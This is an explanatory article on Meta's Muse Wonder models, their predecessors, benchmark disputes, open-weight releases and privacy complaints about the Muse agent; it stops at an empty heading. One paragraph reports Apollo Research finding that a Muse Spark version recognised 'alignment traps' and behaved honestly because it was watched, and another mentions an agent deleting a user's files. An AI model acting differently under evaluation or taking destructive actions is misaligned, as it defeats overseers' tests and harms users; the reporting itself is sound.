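# Meta's Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full

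## Muse Wonder and the terms used to describe it

Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full are large language models that Meta released on 12 October 2026. Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), a division formed in 2025 under Alexandr Wang, built them to run AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks over many steps. *Muse Wonder* (2026), Meta's launch post, calls the pair the company's most capable models and claims state-of-the-art results on personal and professional agent tasks. Wonder is the faster model and Wonder Full the more capable. At launch, developers could use Wonder through Meta's API, while Wonder Full was available only to subscribers of Meta's coding tool. Meta uses the term Active Memory for the models' ability to carry a user's context from one conversation to the next, and Active Focus for their ability to keep pursuing a goal despite obstacles. Meta also claimed to have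 caught up with the best models from any company, as Bell reported in *Meta says it's caught up to the frontier* (2026) for the news site Engadget.

### Models, agents and products

Meta uses the word Muse for its models and for the things it sells, and the two are easy to mix up.

A model is a trained network, made up of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and the arithmetic that turns an input into an output. Muse Wonder accepts text, images, audio and video but returns only text, as Riley reported in *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models* (2026) for the technology site SiliconANGLE. The model alone can therefore write a letter to an insurer but cannot send it.

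An agent is a model in a loop with tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a program that runs code. The harness is the software that runs this loop. It gives the model its instructions, carries out the actions specified in the model's text, and feeds the results back in. Ten days before the Wonder launch, the product designer Mete Polat pointed out that the components of Meta's agent had existed for over a year in products such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, though he credited Meta with putting them together well (Polat, 2026, *What Meta Got Right With Muse*).

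A product is what a customer signs up for. It combines a harness with one or more models, an interface, a price and privacy terms. The Rundown University's *Muse Wonder* (2026), a beginner's guide, follows this distinction, using Wonder for the model, Muse Code for the terminal app that gives access to it, and Muse for the personal agent.

| Name | Kind | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | Model | MSL's first line of models, from version 1.0 in April 2026 to 1.3 in September |
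| Muse Wonder | Model | The faster of the two models of 12 October 2026 |
| Muse Wonder Full | Model | The stronger of the two models of 12 October 2026 |
| Muse Ember | Model | MSL's smallest model, from 9 November 2026, for work that agents repeat all day |
| Muse | Product | A personal agent app, from 8 September 2026 |
| Muse Code | Product | A coding agent for the terminal, on subscription |

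The Muse app was nearly five weeks old when Wonder came out, and Meta planned to change the model inside it without changing the app's name. Keverenge (2026), in *Meta wants Muse to keep up with ChatGPT and Gemini*, presents the new models as a way to make the existing agent more capable. On launch day, Meta promised only that Wonder would "soon power experiences" in it, starting with subscribers. Praise or complaints about the Muse app from September are therefore not evidence about Wonder.

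Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) lists the jobs of Ember, the small model in the table, as tool calls, coding subtasks, routing, extraction and reading long documents. These are parts of an agent's work, and a product can send the routine parts to a cheap model and keep the expensive one for the hard parts.

### An insurance claim, step by step

An insurance claim comes first among the real-world jobs in Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full*, the press release, and the launch post carries a demonstration under that name. Suppose, then, that a pipe bursts above a kitchen and the owner asks an agent to get the repair paid for. A run could go like this:

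1. The harness assembles a prompt. It holds the owner's request, standing instructions, a list of the available tools and whatever notes the product keeps about the owner.
2. The model produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its inputs. Here the call is a search of the owner's mail for the insurance policy.
3. The harness runs the search, adds the policy to the prompt and runs the model again. The policy requires dated photographs and a repair quote within 30 days.
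4. The model produces two more calls at once, one to find the photographs and one to find the plumber's quote.
5. The insurer's website rejects the photographs because the files are too large. The model writes a few lines of code to shrink them, and the harness runs the code.
6. No document gives the date of the leak, so the model's next output is a question to the owner.
7. With the form complete, the model produces a summary and a request for approval. Only after the owner agrees does the harness submit the claim.

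The details are invented, but the press release describes the behavior in the last three steps: trying other approaches, asking for clarification, and checking in before anything important. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call.

In step 5 the agent makes a tool that nobody gave it, which is ordinary for agents of this kind. On launch day Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described an example from his own use to the podcast Cheeky Pint (2026), in *Muse Wonder*. He has Muse watch cameras in a gym and coach mixed martial arts between rounds. The agent writes its own video-processing code, which the user doesn't see, and pulls still frames from the footage. At one point the feedback took 30 seconds of a 60-second break, so Zuckerberg kept telling the agent to speed itself up.

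Long tasks are hard for agents because the chance of making at least one mistake grows with the number of steps. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the task, it finishes a 30-step task with probability 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. If it notices and repairs half of its mistakes, the probability rises to 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. Real steps are not independent or equally hard, so these numbers don't describe any actual product, but they show why a company that sells agents puts so much weight on recovering from errors.

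### Tokens, the context window and training

Language models work in tokens, units of text that are often parts of words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. NVIDIA lists 202,048 for Muse Glimmer, another Meta model. A language model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, given the tokens so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. Images also use tokens, up to 4,096 each in Muse Glimmer, so the photographs of the wet ceiling add to the token count, as the policy does.

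The context window is the number of tokens that a model can take into account at once. Muse Wonder's holds 1 million tokens. That is room for several long books, but an agent can fill it quickly because every document it opens, every tool result and the model's own output take up space. Vercel, a hosting company whose gateway passes requests on to Meta's models, documents for Muse Spark 1.2 that the prompt and the response share the window. The model can't use anything outside the window. A conversation from last spring about a change of insurer has no effect on the claim unless the harness finds it and puts it back in the window. Meta calls the ability that addresses this gap Active Memory.

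Training has two main stages, pretraining and reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict the next token across a very large body of text and other data, and adjusts the parameters when the prediction is poor. The resulting base model has learned a lot about subjects such as insurance law and plumbing, but it hasn't been trained to get a claim paid. Reinforcement learning trains it on tasks of this kind. The model attempts a task, a grader (a program, a person or another model) scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behavior more likely. For the kitchen claim, a grader might award points for a complete form and deduct them for an invented date.

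The grader's rewards shape the model's behavior. VentureBeat reported that Meta penalized the first Muse Spark for excessive thinking time during training, and the model came to solve hard problems with fewer tokens. Zuckerberg told Cheeky Pint that Meta trains its models "end-to-end to be good personal agents", so the target is wider than exam questions or code.

"Thinking" is text that the model generates before its answer, and the reasoning effort setting controls how much it generates. The *Day 0 support* notes for Muse Spark 1.3 from LiteLLM, a tool programmers use to call many companies' models, list five levels: minimal, low, medium, high and xhigh. Max is a further level above xhigh. Reasoning tokens are billed as output tokens, so a higher setting costs more and usually takes longer. Higher settings tend to produce better answers on hard problems but may not help with tasks like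 finding a policy in a mailbox.

The first Muse Spark used computation differently. Its "contemplating" mode, according to Fortune (2026), started several subagents to reason about parts of a task in parallel. With either method, one model can give quite different results depending on how much computation its user pays for.

### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, and a score is usually the percentage of tasks that a model passes. The rule matters as much as the tasks. For example, the testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a version of the Legal Agent Benchmark from Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers. In this version, a model passes a task only if its work meets every criterion and passes checks for invented facts. Riley reports that Muse Wonder Full passed 13.1% of the tasks and the nearest rival passed 8.6%.

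Those figures look very bad but may not be. If a task has twenty criteria and a model meets each of them 90% of the time, it will meet all twenty only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). A benchmark that gave partial credit would score the same work at 90%. Both numbers are correct, but the 90% is more relevant to a law firm that has to fix one paragraph, while the 12% is more relevant to a client who intends to file the document unread.

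The harness can also affect a model's score. The same model may succeed on the kitchen claim in a harness with a tool that reads scanned documents but fail in one without it. Harnesses also differ in how they trim old tool results, how many attempts they allow and whether they send error messages back to the model. Meta says in its developer documentation that Muse Spark works with outside agent programs, including its rival Anthropic's Claude Code, so a "Muse Spark score" could come from any of several harnesses.

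In Meta's launch results, Wonder Full scored 57.5% on SWE-Marathon, a test of long software projects, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46.3%. But Meta acknowledges in the model card, the document that sets out a model's tests and risks, that the models did not run under equal conditions. According to Riley, the scores for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came from a leaderboard, where those models had worked inside Codex and Claude Code, and Meta ran its own model at the xhigh setting. The eleven-point gap is large, but nobody can tell from these figures how much of it is due to the model rather than the test conditions. Meta also calls its runs of competing models best-effort and warns that the prompts and tools may not have suited them, so any error from poor tuning probably favors Meta.

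Other companies' tables have the same problem. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, tried to compare the documents that the leading labs published in early September. They found that labs often test different things and, even on the same benchmark, may use different versions, tools or settings. Scores on several familiar tests had also bunched near the top, where small differences are hard to interpret.

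### What "frontier" means

A frontier model is about as capable as the best models available at the time, so it can lose that status when a rival releases a better one. There is no agreed threshold, and no organization decides which models qualify. There is also no single scale for comparing them, since a model can lead in coding and trail in operating a computer.

Meta's use of the term in 2026 shows how fast that happens. In April the company said that Muse Spark, in contemplating mode, could rival frontier models even at their most intensive reasoning settings, Gemini Deep Think and GPT Pro among them. On 2 September Wang called Spark 1.3 "very competitive with frontier models" in an interview for Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Meta's *Muse Spark* page for developers compared that version with OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Opus 5. Wang's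 description may have been fair for those models, but Campsie and colleagues recount that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in the same week, which made the comparison out of date.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, describes an upgrade to Opus 5 that matches or exceeds Fable 5.1 on many evaluations. So by 12 October, neither of the rival models in Meta's September table was still its developer's best model.

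Muse Wonder had four competitors that month: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, which Meta's model card compares with Wonder Full, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Meta called Wonder "a frontier model that leads on personal and professional agents". These are two separate claims, and a model could meet either without the other. Wonder only has to be roughly level with the other four to be a frontier model, but it has to beat them at agent work to lead on agents.

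## From Llama 4 to Muse Spark 1.3, April 2025 to September 2026

On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, then the newest models in its Llama family. The launch badly hurt its standing with developers. Users found the models uneven, and within days Meta was answering accusations that it had manipulated test results. A year later, Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described the Llama family's reception among users and on independent rankings as "middling".

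### What critics alleged about Llama 4

The more serious accusation was that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test sets, the questions that benchmarks use for scoring. A model trained on those questions and their answers can reproduce them, so its score no longer predicts how it will do on new questions. The claim spread from an anonymous post on a Chinese forum, whose author claimed to have resigned from Meta over the practice but gave no proof. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran generative AI at Meta at the time, denied it on X, writing, "That's simply not true and we would never do that" (quoted in Weiss, 2026, *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, Fortune). He attributed the uneven quality to hosting services that had not finished setting up the models.

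The other accusation concerned LMArena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta advertised a score that put Maverick second there. But that score came from an experimental version that developers could not download. Meta had disclosed in the small print of its launch material that this version was tuned for conversation, and later confirmed it. LMArena's operators said Meta should have made the customization clearer, and they changed their rules. When they ranked the downloadable Maverick, it came in around thirtieth.

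Meta admitted to using a special version but denied training on test questions. Tuning a model to please voters is less serious than training it on the test questions, but it misled anyone who expected the downloaded model to perform as advertised. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had by then left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, went further and told the Financial Times that the team had fudged the results a little by using different models for different benchmarks. LeCun had not run the Llama 4 team. His remark supports the complaint about special versions, but it isn't evidence that Meta trained on the tests.

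### Scale AI and the new division

Meta founded MSL amid Zuckerberg's reported dissatisfaction with Llama's progress and its lag behind OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Roya News' *Meta Launches New Artificial Intelligence Model Named "Muse Spark"* (2026). In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares and labels training data for AI developers. AI Tool Briefing's *Meta's Muse Spark Drops* cites CNBC for the terms. The price valued Scale AI at about $29 billion. As part of the deal, Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's chief AI officer.

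Zuckerberg announced MSL in a memo to his staff on 30 June 2025. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the code-hosting site GitHub, joined Wang to lead work on products, and the memo listed eleven recruits, mostly from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Lucas Beyer, one of the researchers who moved, denied receiving one. In July Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, became MSL's chief scientist.

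Over nine months, the new team rewrote the software and methods Meta used to train models, rather than building on Llama 4. The first result was Muse Spark.

### Muse Spark 1.0, April 2026

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026. As Fortune noted, it was the company's first reasoning model; the Llama models had all answered instantly. Meta claimed in its launch post, *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), that it could now match Llama 4 Maverick's capabilities with "over an order of magnitude less compute", or less than a tenth as much.

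The claim rests on a scaling law, a formula that predicts how a model improves as its developer spends more compute on training. Meta fitted one to a series of small models. In the simplest version, a model's error L falls as a power of the compute C:

L = A · C^(−α)

The values of A and α come from the small training runs. If a new method needs a tenth of the compute to reach a given error, then with equal compute its error is 10^(−α) times that of the old method. For α = 0.05, which is in the range that researchers have measured for language models, this factor is about 0.89. A tenfold reduction in compute can therefore be the same improvement as an 11% reduction in error.

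Meta measured the efficiency of its pretraining method. The claim doesn't mean that Muse Spark cost a tenth as much to train as Maverick, and Meta didn't give a total training cost. Maverick was also a year old and not hard to beat. Meta added that the method was significantly more efficient than "the leading base models available for comparison", which presumably excludes the private base models behind the flagship products of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

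Meta reported two measures for reinforcement learning: pass@1, the share of tasks that the model solves in a single attempt, and pass@16, the share that it solves at least once in sixteen attempts. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt has a 97% chance of at least one success in sixteen, if the attempts are independent. Training can raise pass@1 by making a model repeat one dependable approach, but pass@16 then stalls because the model no longer tries unusual ones. Meta reported that both measures grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of training brought a similar gain. Accuracy also rose on tasks that the team had kept out of training.

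On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model at first improved by thinking longer. The penalty on thinking time then shortened its reasoning to far fewer tokens. After that, its reasoning grew longer again and its scores rose further.

In contemplating mode, which uses parallel subagents, the finished model scored 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and 38% on FrontierScience Research. Meta had also worked with more than 1,000 physicians on training data for health questions. But the company conceded "current performance gaps" in coding and long agent tasks, both of which Wonder would later have to do well. *Life After Llama*, an article from the online school DeepLearning.AI, connects the model's strengths to Meta's products, since many of Meta's billions of users have cameras and health is one of the most common subjects people ask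 AI about.

Artificial Analysis gave Muse Spark 52 points on its Intelligence Index, a composite of many benchmarks. *Meta's Post-Llama Era Begins* (2026), by the software vendor FlowVideo AI, reported that this put the model fourth, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. This was a good result for a team's first model, and after Llama 4 it mattered that an outside firm had measured the score.

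Apollo Research, which examines models for deceptive behavior, tested a near-final version of the model and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed. The model often identified a scenario as an "alignment trap" and reasoned that it should behave honestly because someone was evaluating it. Meta then found initial evidence that this awareness changed the model's behavior on a small subset of alignment tests. None of those tests concerned hazardous capabilities, and Meta decided the finding should not block the release.

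### Versions 1.1 and 1.2

In April only selected partners could use Muse Spark through an API. Version 1.1, released on 9 July, was the first that developers in general could build on, as the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) pointed out in *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*. It was also the first version aimed squarely at agents. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1* lists the main gains as tool use, computer use, coding, and image and video handling.

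*Meta发布多模态推理模型Muse Spark 1.1，强化AI智能体任务能力* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, describes how the model works in more detail. A main agent gathers information, makes a plan and splits the work among subagents that run in parallel. The context window grew to a maximum of 1 million tokens. When operating a computer, the model can choose to click through an interface, write a script or carry out several steps at once. A script is often better for a task like renaming 500 files, because each click could introduce an error.

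Meta said 1.1 surpassed earlier products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but Weiss reported that the company did not say how it compared with the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. On one coding leaderboard, 1.1 trailed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. IT之家 also found that it trailed the older GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on some tests of computer use, long context and coding.

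Meta competed on price instead. DeepLearning.AI's *Meta Sparks A Price War* quotes Zuckerberg as saying that other labs' pricing "is very extreme and has very high margins". The same article notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was about as capable and cost less to run. But Meta can pay for its models out of advertising revenue, which a company that depends on API fees and subscriptions can't do.

Meta released version 1.2 on 5 August, together with a new coding tool, Muse Code. According to Meta's announcement, quoted in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* (Willison, 2026), the company put much more training compute into coding tasks, used a wider variety of training environments, and trained the model together with Muse Code. In Meta's own tests, scores rose from 76.2% to 82.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work in a command-line terminal, and from 53.0% to 59.3% on DeepSWE v1.1,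 which tests long programming tasks (Van Weelie, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code*).

In Artificial Analysis's tests, however, the model's coding score rose by less than one point, while its score for agent work rose by about 9.6 and its overall score rose from 53.2 to about 56.8, according to Tenten's developer site. The small coding gain is strange for an update that Meta had focused on coding. One possible explanation is that training the model inside Muse Code helped it most there, and Artificial Analysis uses its own harness. In September, Meta published a DeepSWE v1.1 score of 55.0% for the same model, about four points lower than the one reported in August. The lower score makes the next version's improvement look larger.

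### Closed weights and the August pledge

Llama's weights, or parameters, had been open since 2023. Anyone could download them, adapt them and run them on their own machines, and thousands of companies and researchers did, according to AI Tool Briefing. Meta did not release Muse Spark's weights. Fortune noted that the first version was even more closed than the paid models of Meta's rivals, because only chosen partners could use its API.

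The closed weights worried developers who had built their products on Llama. A company with its own copy of the weights can keep using a model indefinitely, while an API customer depends on the seller's prices, terms and willingness to keep offering it. Meta said in April that it hoped to open later versions, and Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open source models. Three months later, the software engineer Addy Osmani was still waiting. He called the closed weights "understandable but, I hope, temporary" and asked Meta to publish its benchmark methods, which he expected would settle most of the skepticism about its scores.

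On 10 August Meta announced a partial return to open weights. It released Muse Glimmer, a small model that can run on a personal computer, and said it would give developers access to the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2, as reported in ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). Zuckerberg published a long essay at the same time.

In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg writes that the "defining questions of our age" are who gets to use superintelligence and to what ends. He proposes distributing AI widely and letting each person decide what to use it for. He objects to the view that AI is so dangerous that only a few institutions should control it, arguing that absolute power has not historically led to safe outcomes. He also argues that most other labs build AI for companies and governments, and that power will shift toward large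 institutions if those labs lead.

Wide access is not the same as open weights, however. Much of what the essay promises is access to a service that Meta runs: a personal agent for everyone, free versions for billions of people, and an auction to set the price of extra compute. A person who uses a free agent on Meta's servers can do more than before, but Meta still controls the model unless people can download it.

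The essay also defends distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Trump administration had vowed to stop Chinese companies from doing this with American models, and Anthropic had accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of it. Zuckerberg replied that "you can learn from anything you can observe", according to ABC News. This principle suits a company that is behind, since the leader has the most to lose from it. In *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*, a Constellation Research analyst suspected a simpler motive for the essay, that Zuckerberg wanted to join other AI executives who were already publishing long essays. The analyst found Glimmer far more interesting.

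Glimmer has 30 billion parameters, and Meta distilled it from a larger Muse model, according to Hugging Face (2026), which hosts it. Its Apache 2.0 license lets anyone use, change and sell the model. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026) considered this a step up from the "janky" licenses of the Llama models. Glimmer scored slightly below Qwen3.6, a Chinese open model of similar size, on the Intelligence Index, but it needs unusually little memory for long texts. *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*, by the researcher Sebastian Raschka, showed that each token in the context takes up 52 KiB, against 840 KiB for Google's Gemma 4 31B. A context of 100,000 tokens therefore needs about 5 GiB of memory in Glimmer and 80 GiB in Gemma. This difference could determine whether an agent that has to keep many documents in context can run on someone's own computer.

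The larger model took two more months. Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October, three days after the Wonder launch. Meta's announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), never gives the model a version number, but its artwork file name contains "muse-spark-1-2-open-weights", so Muse Spark Open is very probably the model Meta had promised in August.

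Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Meta advertises that it runs at home on two Apple Mac Studio computers with 512 GB of memory each. The weights fit in the combined 1,024 GB if they are compressed to one byte per parameter, which takes 816 GB, but not at two bytes, which would take 1,632 GB. Few households own two such machines, but companies and universities can afford them, and several hosting services offered the model from the first day.

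The license is stricter than Glimmer's. Its "limited commercial terms" let many developers use the model for free, which implies that some can't. Meta also gave the model extra safety training, because it can't recall the weights or add a filter to them once people have downloaded them. The trade paper DIGITIMES covered the release under the headline *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026).

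Meta opened the larger model, as it had said in August that it would, but by then it had already replaced that model twice, with Spark 1.3 and with Wonder. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reported that Meta wants to keep Wonder proprietary. Meta had given away its best models under Llama, but since August 2026 it has opened small and older models and sold access to the strongest.

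### Muse Spark 1.3 and the September claim of parity

Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September. The announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), already contained much of what Meta would later say about Wonder. The model asks questions when a request is ambiguous, asks the user for help when stuck, and confirms before taking a consequential action. It keeps several tasks separate in one long conversation, so that a correction to one isn't applied to another. Meta trained it in many different harnesses so that it would work in unfamiliar ones, and trained it to report obstacles instead of inventing results.

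Meta's developer page, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3*, compares the new model with its predecessor and two rivals:

| Benchmark | Subject | Spark 1.3 (max) | Spark 1.2 (xhigh) | GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | Opus 5 (max) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPVal-AA v2 (a rating) | Knowledge work | 1754 | 1615 | 1710 | 1824 |
| JobBench | Professional tool use | 64.9 | 61.6 | 45.4 | 65.7 |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial credit | Computer use | 66.9 | 47.6 | 62.7 | 68.3 |
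| OSWorld 2.0, all or nothing | Computer use | 32.0 | 17.9 | 27.3 | 31.4 |
| DeepSearchQA | Web research | 90.3 | 85.9 | 93.1 | 90.4 |
| Agentic IF Index (Meta's own) | Following instructions | 57.8 | 46.2 | 60.5 | 59.1 |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows | 49.6 | 38.2 | 46.7 | 50.3 |
| MRCR, 256,000–512,000 tokens | Long context | 98.5 | 66.3 | 91.5 | no score |
| MRCR, 512,000–1 million tokens | Long context | 98.1 | 55.5 | 73.8 | no score |
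| DeepSWE v1.1 | Long coding tasks | 75.4 | 55.0 | 73.0 | 74.0 |
| SWEAtlas CodeBase QnA | Understanding code | 59.4 | 46.2 | 53.5 | 52.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminal work | 88.8 | 82.9 | 88.8 | 86.7 |

Spark 1.3 beat Opus 5 on all three coding tests. Opus 5 led on nearly all the agent tests, though mostly by about a point. The biggest change is in long context. MRCR tests whether a model can find the right passage among many similar ones, and the score at the greatest lengths rose from 55.5 to 98.1. DataNorth AI's *Meta launches Muse Spark 1.3* singles this out as a new capability for people such as lawyers, who could have the model read a whole case file in one pass.

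Some of the improvement over version 1.2 may come from the difference in reasoning effort, since Meta ran the old model at xhigh and the new one at max. Ordinary developers could not use max on launch day. Meta said it would release the setting after additional safety testing. Because max was unavailable, DataNorth AI advised readers to wait before relying on the headline scores. With Llama 4, Meta had also published a score from a version most people couldn't run, but this time it labeled the version in its table and announced the delay at the start.

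The price stayed at $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. But early users found that the model used about three times as many tokens as version 1.2, which would roughly triple the bill for the same work. Meta also offered rates of $0.10 and $0.20 to customers who let it use their data to improve its products. DataNorth AI advised against using that option for customer data or private source code.

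Artificial Analysis gave the max version 62 points on the Intelligence Index, placing it third behind Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. The firm noted that this version was in limited preview for Meta's partners (Wheatley, 2026, *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI*, SiliconANGLE). This was Meta's best position since the overhaul, one rank higher than in April. The rise from 52 to 62 points is harder to interpret because the firm changes the component tests between versions of the index.

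The headline on Wheatley's article was the first prominent report that Meta had drawn level with its rivals, but "caught up" was the outlet's wording. Wang had told Bloomberg that Spark 1.3 was "competitive" with Fable 5.1 and "better than" GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at writing code, and that it outperformed every current Chinese model. His claim about Sol fits Meta's table, where Spark 1.3 leads on most tests and trails only on web research and following instructions. The table doesn't include Fable 5.1, which ranked ahead of Spark 1.3 on the Intelligence Index. Bloomberg described Meta in its headline as "edging closer to rivals", which fits the evidence better.

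Less than six weeks before Meta said in October that Wonder had caught up with the frontier, readers had seen much the same news about Spark 1.3. Either Spark 1.3 was already level with the best models, and Wonder was not Meta's first frontier model, or the September headline was premature and Wang's "competitive" meant close behind.

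## The Muse personal agent and the complaints about privacy, September and October 2026

Within a week, Meta was using Spark 1.3 as the model behind its Muse app, which launched on 8 September, according to *What is Meta Muse?* (2026), a guide from the software vendor eesel. Muse can send email, book travel, fill in forms and negotiate a bill for its user. The app launched only in the United States, for people aged 18 and over, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026).

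In October, Meta promised to move the Muse personal agent to Wonder. Most of the complaints about the app concern what it can access on people's phones and computers, and a better model in the same app would have the same access.

### A computer in Meta's cloud

Each Muse user gets a virtual machine, which is software that behaves like a separate computer, on Meta's servers. It holds the agent, a browser, the user's data and the logins for any service the user connects, and no other person's agent can reach it, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). The user messages Muse as they would a person, in the Muse app, on the web or in WhatsApp, and can watch it use the browser. Because the machine is in the cloud, Muse keeps working after the user closes the app, and it sends a message when something changes or when it needs approval.

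A second agent, Sentinel, runs separately from Muse on the same machine. Muse proposes an action, and Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user to decide. According to Meta, nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. Because Sentinel is separate, its checks still apply if Muse makes a mistake or follows the wrong person's instructions.

Meta also keeps passwords and card numbers away from the model. Muse can use a stored login without reading it, presumably because other software fills in the form. Stripe's Link payment service creates a single-use card number for each purchase.

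Muse asks before sensitive actions but carries on with low-risk tasks that the user has already authorized, because asking before every click would be tiresome and might not be safer. Meta's executives said that people who face too many requests start approving them by reflex, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. Sensitive actions are hard to separate from low-risk ones. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, had drawn wide attention by describing how OpenClaw, another agent, deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email.

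### One task, from request to purchase

Suppose a user asks Muse to organize dinner for eight on Saturday. Meta mentions most parts of this task in its launch post, but the order and details here are illustrative.

| Step | What happens | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user sends the request in WhatsApp | None needed |
| 2 | Muse looks up recipes the user saved on Instagram and the guests' dietary restrictions in its memory | No new request |
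| 3 | Muse checks the user's calendar and email for clashes | Covered by the read access that the user gave when connecting the accounts |
| 4 | Muse drafts the invitations and is ready to send them | **Muse asks the user**, who must also have allowed it to send mail |
| 5 | The user closes the app; a guest replies that she is vegan, and Muse changes the menu | No new request |
| 6 | Muse fills a basket on a grocery site | Sentinel checks the traffic, and the user can watch |
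| 7 | Muse is ready to pay with a single-use card | **Muse asks the user** |

Muse requests the user's permission twice, each time before an action that affects the outside world. All its reading relies on permissions the user gave earlier, perhaps weeks before on a setup screen. Most of the later complaints were about this reading.

Some companies don't let agents do this kind of work. Amazon doesn't let Muse shop on its site, and Axios noted that the restaurant-booking service Resy deletes the accounts of people who use automated agents.

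### What Muse can reach, and what Meta may do with it

Muse needs to connect to email, calendars, finances, health and fitness data and smart-home apps. SiliconANGLE pointed out that this is far more data than Facebook and Instagram can access. Meta's launch artwork also shows workplace tools such as Slack, Dropbox and QuickBooks. Privacy advocates, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center in *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*, objected to the scale of this access.

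Meta stores the data in the user's virtual machine, which other users can't access but which runs on Meta's infrastructure. Meta has announced a second version, Muse Confidential VM, which it planned to introduce before the end of 2026. This version would encrypt everything with a key only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it", which implies that Meta can access the ordinary version.

Meta may use people's queries by default, although they can opt out of having their interactions train its models. Opting out doesn't undo training that has already happened. Meta says it doesn't share conversations or the data in the virtual machine with its ad systems, and the app carries no ads. Wang told Axios that the company was exploring commerce as a source of revenue, so Meta could still make money from what people buy through Muse.

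Users can disconnect a service at any time, or limit Muse to reading mail without sending it. They can also grant permission for a single task or transaction, or for a set period. Muse shows them everything it has done and plans to do. They can tell Muse to "forget" a memory, but Meta doesn't say in the launch post whether this also deletes the conversation or email that the memory came from.

The dinner guests have none of these controls. Muse can remember a guest's allergy because the host once mentioned it, even if the guest has never heard of Muse. Krištopaitytė (2026) raised this problem in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, written for the news site Cybernews.

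Paul Walsh made harsher allegations in *Meta's Muse AI agent is a commercial surveillance network* (2026). He writes that Muse builds detailed profiles of people's relationships, including people who never installed it, and updates them every hour. He also says that internal instructions exposed by TIME magazine show that Muse analyzes how to influence people's behavior. Walsh is openly hostile to Meta, and his account of the instructions is second-hand. An assistant that plans dinners needs some notes on the guests, so the profiles themselves are less worrying than the uses Walsh describes, and his claims about those uses would need much better evidence.

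### The Muse Image dispute

Meta had already lost some goodwill over the summer. On 7 July it launched Muse Image, an image generator in its Meta AI chatbot, with a feature that drew on photos from public Instagram accounts. According to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *Ex-Muse Me?* (2026), anyone with a person's username could generate images with that person's face, and the person was not notified. Meta turned the feature on by default for all public accounts, though their owners could opt out.

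Users and organizations including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA objected, and Meta withdrew the feature after three days. The law firm CMS recounts this in *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026) and adds that the technology was not new. People objected to Meta using their public photos in this way. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta's AI Uses Instagram Photos Without Explicit Consent, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026), opting out also did not affect pictures that other people had already made.

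The dispute over Muse Image helps explain why, two months later, many people were ready to believe that the agent had misused people's messages. Muse Image is a separate product from the agent, and the dispute is not evidence that the agent did so.

### Jason Aten's messages

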